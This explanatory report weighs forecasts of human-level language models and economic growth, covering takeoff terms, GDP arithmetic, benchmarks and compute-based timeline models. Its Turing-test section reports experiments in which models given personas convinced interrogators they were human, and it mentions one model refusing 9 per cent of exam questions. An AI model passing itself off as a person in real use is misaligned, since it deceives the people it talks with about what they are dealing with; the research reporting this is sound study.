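# Human-level language models within a decade: how to judge the forecasts and what they imply for economic growth

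## The two questions: when models reach human level, and what growth does next

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. Since about 2020, some forecasters have expected language models to match people on language tasks within five to ten years. People who share that expectation disagree enormously about what comes next. Some expect a large change that, like the internet, spreads over decades while the economy grows about as fast as before. Others expect yearly growth to rise within a few years to several times its modern rate, which has never happened in a country that was already rich.

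A forecast in this field has two parts, a date and a growth rate. The date is for the arrival of a *human-level language model*, meaning a model that does tasks carried out through text about as well as a competent person. A forecaster with a *short timeline* expects one within about ten years of making the forecast. The growth rate is for the economy afterwards, and the date does not determine it. A forecaster can consistently expect human-level models by 2030 and 2 per cent growth in 2040, or expect the models to take forty years to arrive and then transform the economy.

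### How a language model works

Developers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights, which hold nothing useful at the start. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism determines which earlier words matter most for the current word.

The first stage of training is *pre-training*. The developers cut a vast amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the network, which at each point gives a probability for every possible next token. A training program then measures the error from the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If that probability was one half, the error is 1 bit; at one quarter it is 2 bits, at one eighth 3 bits, and at certainty zero. The program shifts all the weights slightly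 in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

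Developers train language models to imitate human text, as Sempere (2023) notes in a review of a method for forecasting human-level AI. Imitating text well requires knowledge of its subject. For example, a network cannot predict the next line of a chemistry textbook very well unless its weights somehow encode a fair amount of chemistry, which is how training a model to predict text gives it so much ability.

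A freshly pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on worked examples and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and the training program rewards the good ones. In one version, people judge the answers. In another, which suits mathematics and programming, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a checking program marks them right or wrong, and the weights are adjusted to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Pre-training rewards the model for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. With a good checking program, the model is instead rewarded for any correct answer, even one nobody has written down, so the method itself does not limit the model to human level.

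Reinforcement learning also produced the "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They use more computing power on each question and do better on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the improvement during 2025 to this kind of further training and to the use of more computing power when models answer questions. Earlier gains had come mostly from making models bigger.

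An *agent* is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software, known as scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. If the goal is to repair a bug, the model might start by writing a command to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text the model is working from. The model then writes a change and a command to run the tests. If the tests fail, the scaffolding adds the error message to the text and the model tries again, until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model only writes text throughout, so "tasks carried out through text" include most of what a person does at a computer, but not physical work such as plumbing.

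### Capability, impact and the trouble with "slow"

Writers on AI use the word *takeoff* for the period in which AI reaches human level and goes beyond it. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, which presents the approach behind Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, distinguishes two kinds. *Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI abilities improve around human level. *Impact takeoff* is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow around that time. This report focuses on the economic effects.

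Economic impact usually lags behind what models can do. A model might be able to do a fifth of an insurance company's paperwork in March and still be doing none of it in December, because the records are in a thirty-year-old database, the regulator requires a named person to sign, and the managers don't trust the model yet. Computers took decades to make a visible difference to growth figures. But impact could also grow faster than capability for a while, if companies leave capable models unused and then put them all to work at once.

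Each kind of takeoff has a size, a speed and a degree of continuity, and people often confuse them. Suppose the share of office text tasks that models can do rises from 20 to 100 per cent, at about four and a half points a month. This change is *continuous*, since it follows the earlier trend and people could have predicted it by extending that trend, but it takes only eighteen months. Now suppose a software update makes every programmer 1 per cent more productive overnight. This change is discontinuous, but so small that hardly anyone would care.

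The usual vocabulary makes this worse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, popularised "slow takeoff" for smooth change, but many readers took it to mean change that takes many years. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objected that smooth change may well take less calendar time than sharp change. On this view, if change is smooth, middling AI systems help build better ones early on and progress speeds up throughout, whereas if it is sharp, nobody puts AI seriously to work on AI development until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, but "slow" is still the wrong word for a takeoff that might be faster.

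Sammy Martin, a researcher who took part in the same debates, treats continuous versus discontinuous and fast versus slow as two axes that are not entirely independent. In *Modelling Continuous Progress*, Martin reports near-universal agreement that progress would be very fast once artificial general intelligence exists (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The dispute was about continuity. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a sudden break, while Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson expected continuous change that was still very fast by historical standards. The near-universal agreement was within a small circle of people who had thought about AI risk for years, and many economists would not have agreed.

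Martin also points out that whether a change counts as continuous depends on the trend one compares it with. World output over the past 10,000 years fits a single curve whose growth rate keeps rising, and the industrial revolution continues that curve, even though it was sudden on the scale of millennia. Anyone who says AI will or won't "break the trend" should therefore specify which trend they mean.

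### How transformative is "transformative"?

The term for the size of AI's effects, "transformative AI", is also used inconsistently. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think tank CFG, found that others use the term for much smaller changes, with some definitions requiring only the reorganisation of a few industries.

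Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, proposed splitting the term "transformative AI" into two levels. *Transformative* AI changes society about as much as electricity or the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative* AI changes it as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A later version of the paper adds a lower level, *narrowly transformative* AI, which permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. At every level, the change is practically irreversible. The levels differ in the breadth of the change (how much of life it affects) and its extremity (how large it is for the time it takes). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that forecasters can look for the middle level in a rise in productivity across the whole economy. The top level would appear as a radical change in measures of human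 progress and well-being.

They think bigger language models could plausibly reach the middle grade. They think the top grade would take systems that together do most economically relevant work, or that automate a substantial part of science. One grade can also lead to the next. Steam power, a transformative technology, helped start a radical transformation. Historically, transformative technologies have always preceded radical transformations, though many of them never led to one.

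An early attempt to put human-level language models on this scale came in a forum discussion of a post by gwern (2020), *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, which linked to an OpenAI paper on how prediction error falls as models grow. The question was what it would be worth if the curves continued until a model predicted text as well as a person does. One participant answered that this could plausibly happen within ten years and would be transformative in the way nuclear power was, without starting a new industrial revolution. The participant argued that such a model would generate superb text but be a hopeless agent, because it could not plan over long periods or work out new kinds of action. Those problems looked to the participant as hard as language itself, so two or three breakthroughs would remain. The other side replied that developers could probably retrain a text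 predictor as an agent or build it into a larger system that searches through possible actions, and that, failing this, it might automate enough jobs to pay for the missing research.

The reply has held up better on the engineering. Agents built around language models are now ordinary commercial products, and nobody had to solve planning as a separate problem first. The economic half of the claim is still unresolved, and it could be right for a different reason if agents work but growth stays ordinary.

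### Growth arithmetic

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP leaves out price rises, and economic growth is the yearly percentage change in real GDP. Growth in rich economies is about 2 per cent.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in output over time. At an annual growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives approximately the same answer.

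| Yearly growth | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 158 |
| 10.4% | 7 | 269 |
| 15% | 5 | 405 |
| 19% | 4 | 569 |

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* says 15 years is basically the fastest that US output has ever doubled. That is about right if we exclude the rise from the Depression to wartime production. The commenter then imagines output doubling in 15 years and again in 7, and says an observer would feel sure of a new growth regime only at the end of the second doubling, 22 years after the start.

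The 19 per cent row matters because forecasters commonly define a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* quotes this definition. Doubling in four years means growing 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff involves growth more than nine times the normal rate of a rich country.

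That post also argues that steady progress in AI can show up abruptly in GDP. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AI accounts for 0.1 per cent of output today and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 2 per cent. Total growth is 2.1 per cent in the first year and 2.7 per cent in the fourth, which is well within the range of an ordinary boom. It then reaches 7 per cent in the seventh year, 20 per cent in the ninth and 31 per cent in the tenth. AI grows at the same rate throughout, but total growth rises because AI becomes a larger share of output. Four years of ordinary growth are therefore weak evidence against a later jump, although the example doesn't show that anything could keep doubling every year for a decade, or that the rest of the economy would keep up with it.

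A *jump in growth*, as used here, takes the yearly growth rate to several times its modern level within a few years. A one-off gain can be large without doing this. If AI makes the economy 10 per cent bigger than it would have been, and the gain arrives over ten years, yearly growth rises from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent for those ten years and then falls back. In a large economy, that gain would still be worth trillions of dollars a year.

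Output can rise because people work more, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of both. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists calculate it as what remains after they have accounted for the other two:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours)

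Suppose output grows by 2.5 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 0.75 per cent, and a third of income goes to capital. Capital then accounts for 1 point of growth and labour for half a point, which leaves 1 point for total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity grows by 1.75 per cent, of which 1 point comes from TFP and 0.75 points from extra capital per hour worked. The distinction matters for AI because building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models it runs turn out to be useless, whereas TFP rises when the same workers and machines are used better.

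### Who expects what

Forecasts differ on both when AGI will arrive and how it will affect growth. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AGI is about a decade away and expects economic growth to continue at 2 per cent. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AGI arrives early and the economy then takes off. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", expect change to take decades, without a sudden jump.

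Christiano belongs with those who expect a jump in growth, despite the phrase "slow takeoff". In a passage that Martin quotes, Christiano expects AI that produces about 50 per cent yearly growth to come years before AI that produces 100 per cent. Raemon recalls that Christiano also expected longer timelines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to place. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for a combination linked to Altman, but the case is mostly about safety, and a slow takeoff in this sense is compatible with either column.

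| | Growth changes gradually | Growth jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Karpathy | *AI 2027* |
| **Long timeline** | Narayanan and Kapoor | Christiano (as of 2018) |

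## Deciding what counts as human level on language tasks

A forecaster's timeline depends partly on what they mean by "human level". People use "human-level AI" to mean both AI that predicts the next word better than people do and AI that beats top professionals at every desk job. Language models had reached the first level by about 2019, while the median expert in a 2026 survey doesn't expect the second until 2050.

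Comparing two forecasters doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because they may also disagree about AI. A single survey of AI researchers gives a cleaner comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives the survey's median dates for two milestones that sound almost the same but are 69 years apart: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

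### Predicting the next word

The easiest test is next-token prediction, the task on which developers pre-train the models. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people work through random passages of web text, guessing one token at a time and seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56 per cent of the time, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored about the average.

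Models are trained to give probabilities, not single guesses, so in a second experiment researchers showed 54 people pairs of candidate tokens and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate human *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average error in bits. A perplexity of 16 means being as unsure as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The estimate is rough because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities and the website offered only eleven probability settings. In the guessing game, counting only tokens that are whole words narrowed the gap between people and models considerably.

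Some participants in the 2020 forum discussion wondered when models would predict text as well as a person, but models probably already did. Their question was understandable, because a commonly cited presentation from that year put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which made people look much better at the task. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to an earlier study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The study fitted a curve to the ratings of much weaker models and extended it far beyond the data.

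Passing this test is weak evidence that a model writes well. A predictor must assign probabilities to everything that might plausibly come next, including rare surnames and photo captions, while a writer needs only one good continuation. GPT-2 was better than people at prediction but clearly worse at writing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good next-token predictor may still plan poorly, and that models may owe some of their lead over people at prediction to knowing more facts.

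### Passing for a person in conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. His standard was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure often taken as his pass mark, fooling 30 per cent of interrogators after five minutes, was only a prediction about machines around the year 2000.

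Modern researchers mostly use a simpler version of the Turing test, and the date of the first pass depends on the version used. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each participant a five-minute chat with one partner, either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people, so it is debatable whether GPT-4 passed.

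The harder version of the test puts a person and a machine side by side. Jones and Bergen first released results from it in 2025 and published them, with a longer follow-up, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Their participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and machine witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Interrogators who can't tell the difference will pick the machine half the time, so the pass mark is 50 per cent.

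| System | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only when told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without the persona, its score wasn't significantly better than ELIZA's in either group of participants, even though its instructions said that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator. With the persona, interrogators chose it over real people nearly three times in four, so it seems to have matched their idea of a human better than the real people did. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes, interrogators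 still picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finnish, which has less training text and a colloquial form very different from the written one. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona instructions and let games run for 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided. Treating slang as a sign of humanity misled many judges. With only 36 judges, though, the result is also consistent with judges in general being right about two-thirds of the time.

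Conversation tests leave out most of what an employer would pay for. In the American experiments, only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so a model can fail by being too capable. A forecaster who expects economic effects from a pass is relying on a test of how well a model charms people and hides that it is a machine.

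### Expert exams

Exams test knowledge and reasoning directly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) has about 2,500 questions with checkable answers, collected from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The best model scored 8 per cent in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

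The rise looks steeper than the underlying progress, partly because the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so the first scores were bound to be low. Fable 5.2 also had tools, whereas the early models answered unaided. Safeguards, by contrast, can make a score understate a model's ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent run in which the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 53 per cent, a record at the time, while refusing 9 per cent of the questions.

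Human level is hard to define on this exam. A specialist in Roman inscriptions might answer the question on inscriptions and nothing in organic chemistry. Most people would score close to zero, so a model that scored 8 per cent was probably already ahead of nearly everyone on the exam as a whole, but well behind each specialist in their own field. A forecaster who names this test also has to say whether the model is being compared with one person or with a hundred different experts.

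Unlike most work tasks, an exam question comes with everything needed to answer it and has one correct answer. AI benchmarks are also lopsided in their choice of subjects. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that topics like maths and coding receive 39.7 per cent of the effort that goes into AI benchmarks, though the related occupations make up 3.5 per cent of American jobs. Even GDPval, which OpenAI built from professionals' own work, covers only 44 of the 1,016 occupations in the US government's classification.

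### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests something closer to a job. AI agents attempt real projects that freelancers were paid to do, and human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent at a high effort setting, while Anthropic reports about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

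These numbers are closer to human level than they look. Suppose a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, did the same projects. Evaluators would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's work and sometimes the second's, and ties would count in the second's favour, so the second would score somewhat over 50 per cent. A model that matched professionals would therefore score above 50 per cent, but probably well below 100. Finding a more precise figure would require a second set of freelancers to do the same projects.

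The index is also stricter than a test of language tasks alone, because many of the projects end in an animation, an architectural drawing or a 3D model. A system could match people at everything they do through text and still lose marks for poor visual work. The index is lenient in other ways. A freelance project has a written brief and a definite end, and the agent never has to learn how a particular office works or remember a client's complaint from months earlier.

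### The demanding definitions

The hardest milestones have been forecast but have no agreed test yet. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. The bar is fairly low because the comparison is with an ordinary person, but the agent can't make up for a missing ability by excelling at another. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg put the chance of reaching it by then at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional estimate.

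*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much stricter standard. It asks when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

Both dates are conditional on the milestone arriving this century and would be later without that condition. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it arrives by 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. However, the panel answered in April and May 2026, months before Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on freelance work, and some members might give earlier dates now.

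Legg's estimate and the panel's are more than twenty years apart. The definitions explain only some of the gap. Under "every occupation", the date depends on the last desk job to be automated, perhaps that of a judge or a hostage negotiator. But Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions.

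### Uneven ability

The definition of human level matters so much because models improve faster at some tasks than at others. In pre-release testing, the model underlying Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. Very few mathematicians could do that in a year. Yet the same model fell short of an ordinary freelancer on more than half the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

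Training accounts for part of the pattern, because reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers improves models' mathematics and code more easily than their tact. METR (2026), best known for measuring how long a task models can complete, found the same divide when it tested Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on verifiable tasks but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Two months earlier, Anthropic had rated the previous version well below its own researchers and engineers at such work in that model's *System Card* (2026).

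Learning on the job may be the most important thing that models still do worse than people. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described this problem in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick clips. Their first attempts were decent, but they lost what they had learned about his preferences by the end of each session, while a human editor improves over six months of small corrections. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

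Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032. One *AI 2027* co-author replied with the end of 2028, reasoning that AI systems would by then be speeding up the research needed to fix the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought models could learn from feedback much as people do, but were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn the same thing. Greenblatt also thought that something other than this gap was limiting models on most useful tasks.

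The essay describes the models of mid-2025, and the evidence from 2026 bears on the question only indirectly. METR's doubts about automating research fit Patel's account, because research involves judgement built up over months, but they would also fit if models had poor ideas. A direct test would put a model and a new employee in the same job for six months and compare how much each improved.

Some smaller gaps come from a lack of experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. That hardly matters for most paid work, but it would under a definition of human level that requires every ability.

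A single date for human-level performance hides the differences in when models match people on each task. Suppose office work consists of 100 text tasks, and models match people on 50 of them by 2025, 80 by 2028, 95 by 2033 and all 100 by 2050. A forecaster who requires half the tasks says 2025, one who requires 95 per cent says 2033, and one who requires every task says 2050, though all three expect the same progress. By 2050 the models would also be far better than people at most of the other tasks, so there might never be a year in which they were simply "at human level".

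### Resolving a forecast from 2020

Suppose a forecaster predicted at the end of 2020 that human-level language models would arrive in five to ten years, but didn't define "human-level". The forecast window runs from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. The exam and the freelance index didn't exist in 2020, so their 50 per cent pass marks were chosen with hindsight.

| Test | Position in December 2026 | Verdict on the forecast |
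|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next word better than people | Models did this by about 2019 | Wrong: it had already happened |
| Passes for a person in a five-minute, three-way chat | Models did this in 2025 | Nearly right, slightly too late |
| Scores 50% on Humanity's Last Exam | Models did this by mid-2026 | Right |
| Matches the professional on 50% of Remote Labor Index projects | 41.3% | Open, probably right |
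| Minimal AGI | Legg: 65% chance before 2028 | Open, probably right if Legg is |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2047 and 2050 | Open, probably much too early |

The freelance verdict is fairly safe at that pass mark, because the best score rose by almost 39 points in thirteen months and needs another nine in the next four years to reach it. If parity is really at 80 per cent, the forecast is more likely to fail.

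Forecasters and critics can claim almost any result if they pick the test afterwards. A forecast therefore needs to name the tasks, the people the model has to match, the tools it may use and the score that counts as a pass. The freelance index is the most useful of these tests for a forecast about economic growth, because it measures work that somebody was willing to pay for. The 2020 forecast is on course by that standard, but it is too early to call it correct.

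## Estimating a date from computing power and data

In the oldest quantitative argument for short timelines, a forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level model, then works out when a developer will be able to afford it. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. If a human-level model needed 10²⁹ FLOP, and the computation available to developers grew tenfold every year, the model would arrive five and a half years after GPT-3.

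The growth rate is fairly easy to measure, but the threshold is much harder to estimate because nobody can know how much computing power it would take to train a model that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters have had to infer it indirectly, and their guesses have differed by many factors of ten.

### What a scaling law predicts

As developers make a language model bigger and train it on more text, its average error at predicting the next token, called the *loss*, falls along a smooth curve. The formula for that curve is a *scaling law*. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

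L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from several hundred training runs: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text isn't fully predictable. For example, many surnames could follow "Dear Mrs". A/N^α is the extra error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error due to the limited amount of text. Multiplying the number of weights or the amount of text by ten roughly halves the corresponding term.

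| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the weights and text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Chinchilla has fewer than half as many weights as GPT-3 but a lower loss, because it trained on almost five times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate.

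Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the enlarged Chinchilla would need a hundred times as much computation as the original. Its perplexity would fall from 6.9 to 6.1, which is like choosing among about six equally likely tokens instead of seven.

A model's loss is an average over every token, so it doesn't show what the model can do. A model could lower it by getting better at punctuation or by learning to finish proofs. In OpenAI's 2020 models, scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words barely improved with size at first, then rose sharply in the larger models, while the loss fell smoothly throughout. Training after the prediction stage can also greatly improve a model's abilities. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions. A year later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn a related model, GPT-4o, into o1, which scored about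 70 per cent, roughly as well as people with doctorates in the relevant field.

### Extrapolating benchmark scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used benchmark results to estimate how ability changes with loss. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3, on dozens of benchmarks, including tests of translation, reading comprehension and common sense. Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's loss, fitted straight lines and S-curves, and used an earlier OpenAI scaling law to convert loss into FLOP and dollars. Plotting scores against model size would have been misleading because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which favoured the small ones.

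Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, which would cost about $1 billion. Finnveden thought 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much as GPT-3 would more likely than not be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but Finnveden expected better software and cheaper chips to bring the cost down to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. Large technology companies can pay that much, so the implied date was roughly 2025 to 2030.

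Finnveden thought a model with near-perfect scores could quite easily be adapted to customer service, routine personal assistance and jobs such as finding citations, though the rollout might take years. But it would probably not automate most of the economy, and would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks.

The estimate put the cost too high. GPT-4 was near the top of several of these benchmarks in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has a forecasting tool called the *Direct Approach interactive model*, which puts the cost of that year's largest training run at about $61 million. The general method has held up better. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 model sizes across a 100,000-fold range of computation and finds that overall scores follow a fairly smooth S-curve.

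The bigger problem is that the method only estimates when models will score highly on the benchmarks. Many benchmark designers had kept only the questions that models of the time got wrong, so a high score is hard to interpret. Finnveden also thought that no score on these benchmarks would give much direct evidence about long-term planning or original science. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, forecasters can no longer use it to track further progress.

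### Comparing with the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, inferred the threshold from biology, an idea that goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. Cotra's milestone, transformative AI, was far more demanding than good benchmark scores. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined it as software that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

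The central calculation starts with the brain, which performs something like 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra multiplied this by ten because artificial networks are probably less efficient, then converted the result into a number of weights. She used a scaling law to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need.

The computation needed for training also depends on how long each example lasts, which Cotra called the *effective horizon length*. GPT-3 gets feedback after every token, which a person takes about a quarter of a second to read. Somebody learning to run a project may wait days to find out whether a plan worked. Training a network on tasks with feedback that slow could take 100,000 times as much computation, or more.

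Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra tried short, medium and long ones. Cotra also included stranger reference points, such as the about 10⁴¹ FLOP performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra took a weighted average and compared it with a forecast of how much computation developers could afford. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra brought the median forward to 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030.

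The dates forecast in 2020 now look too late, mainly because *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, has grown faster than assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumption of growth of about 3.6 times a year with the 10.7 times that Epoch AI measured. Cotra's model required growth of roughly twelve factors of ten, which would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

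Cotra had been about right on spending and chip prices, but badly wrong on algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold. Cotra's estimate was based mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two and a half years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Even halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. By then, recognising images to a 2012 standard was an easy problem, and efficiency improves faster on hard ones. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

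In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, sees this as a partial vindication of Cotra's model, since correcting the inputs gives a date close to current opinion. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that estimating the computation required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

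It is too early to say whether Cotra got the threshold right, because nobody has trained a model that meets the definition. Agreement with current opinion is a weak test, since that opinion could also be wrong. The clearer fault is overconfidence. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. As a result, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

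### Telling model text from human text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to estimate the threshold without using the human brain as a reference. They assume that if expert judges can't tell a model's work from a professional's, the model must be at least as competent as the professional. On this assumption, a model can do mathematics if experts can't tell its papers from those of mathematicians.

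The scaling law gives an estimate of how many tokens an ideal judge needs to tell the model's text from a person's. The part of the loss above E measures how far the model's predictions are from the real distribution of human text, and it equals the average evidence the judge gets from each token about whether a person or the model wrote it. For Chinchilla, this excess loss is 0.247 nats per token. A judge who starts out undecided and wants to be 90 per cent sure needs odds of nine to one, which takes about ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence, or roughly nine tokens.

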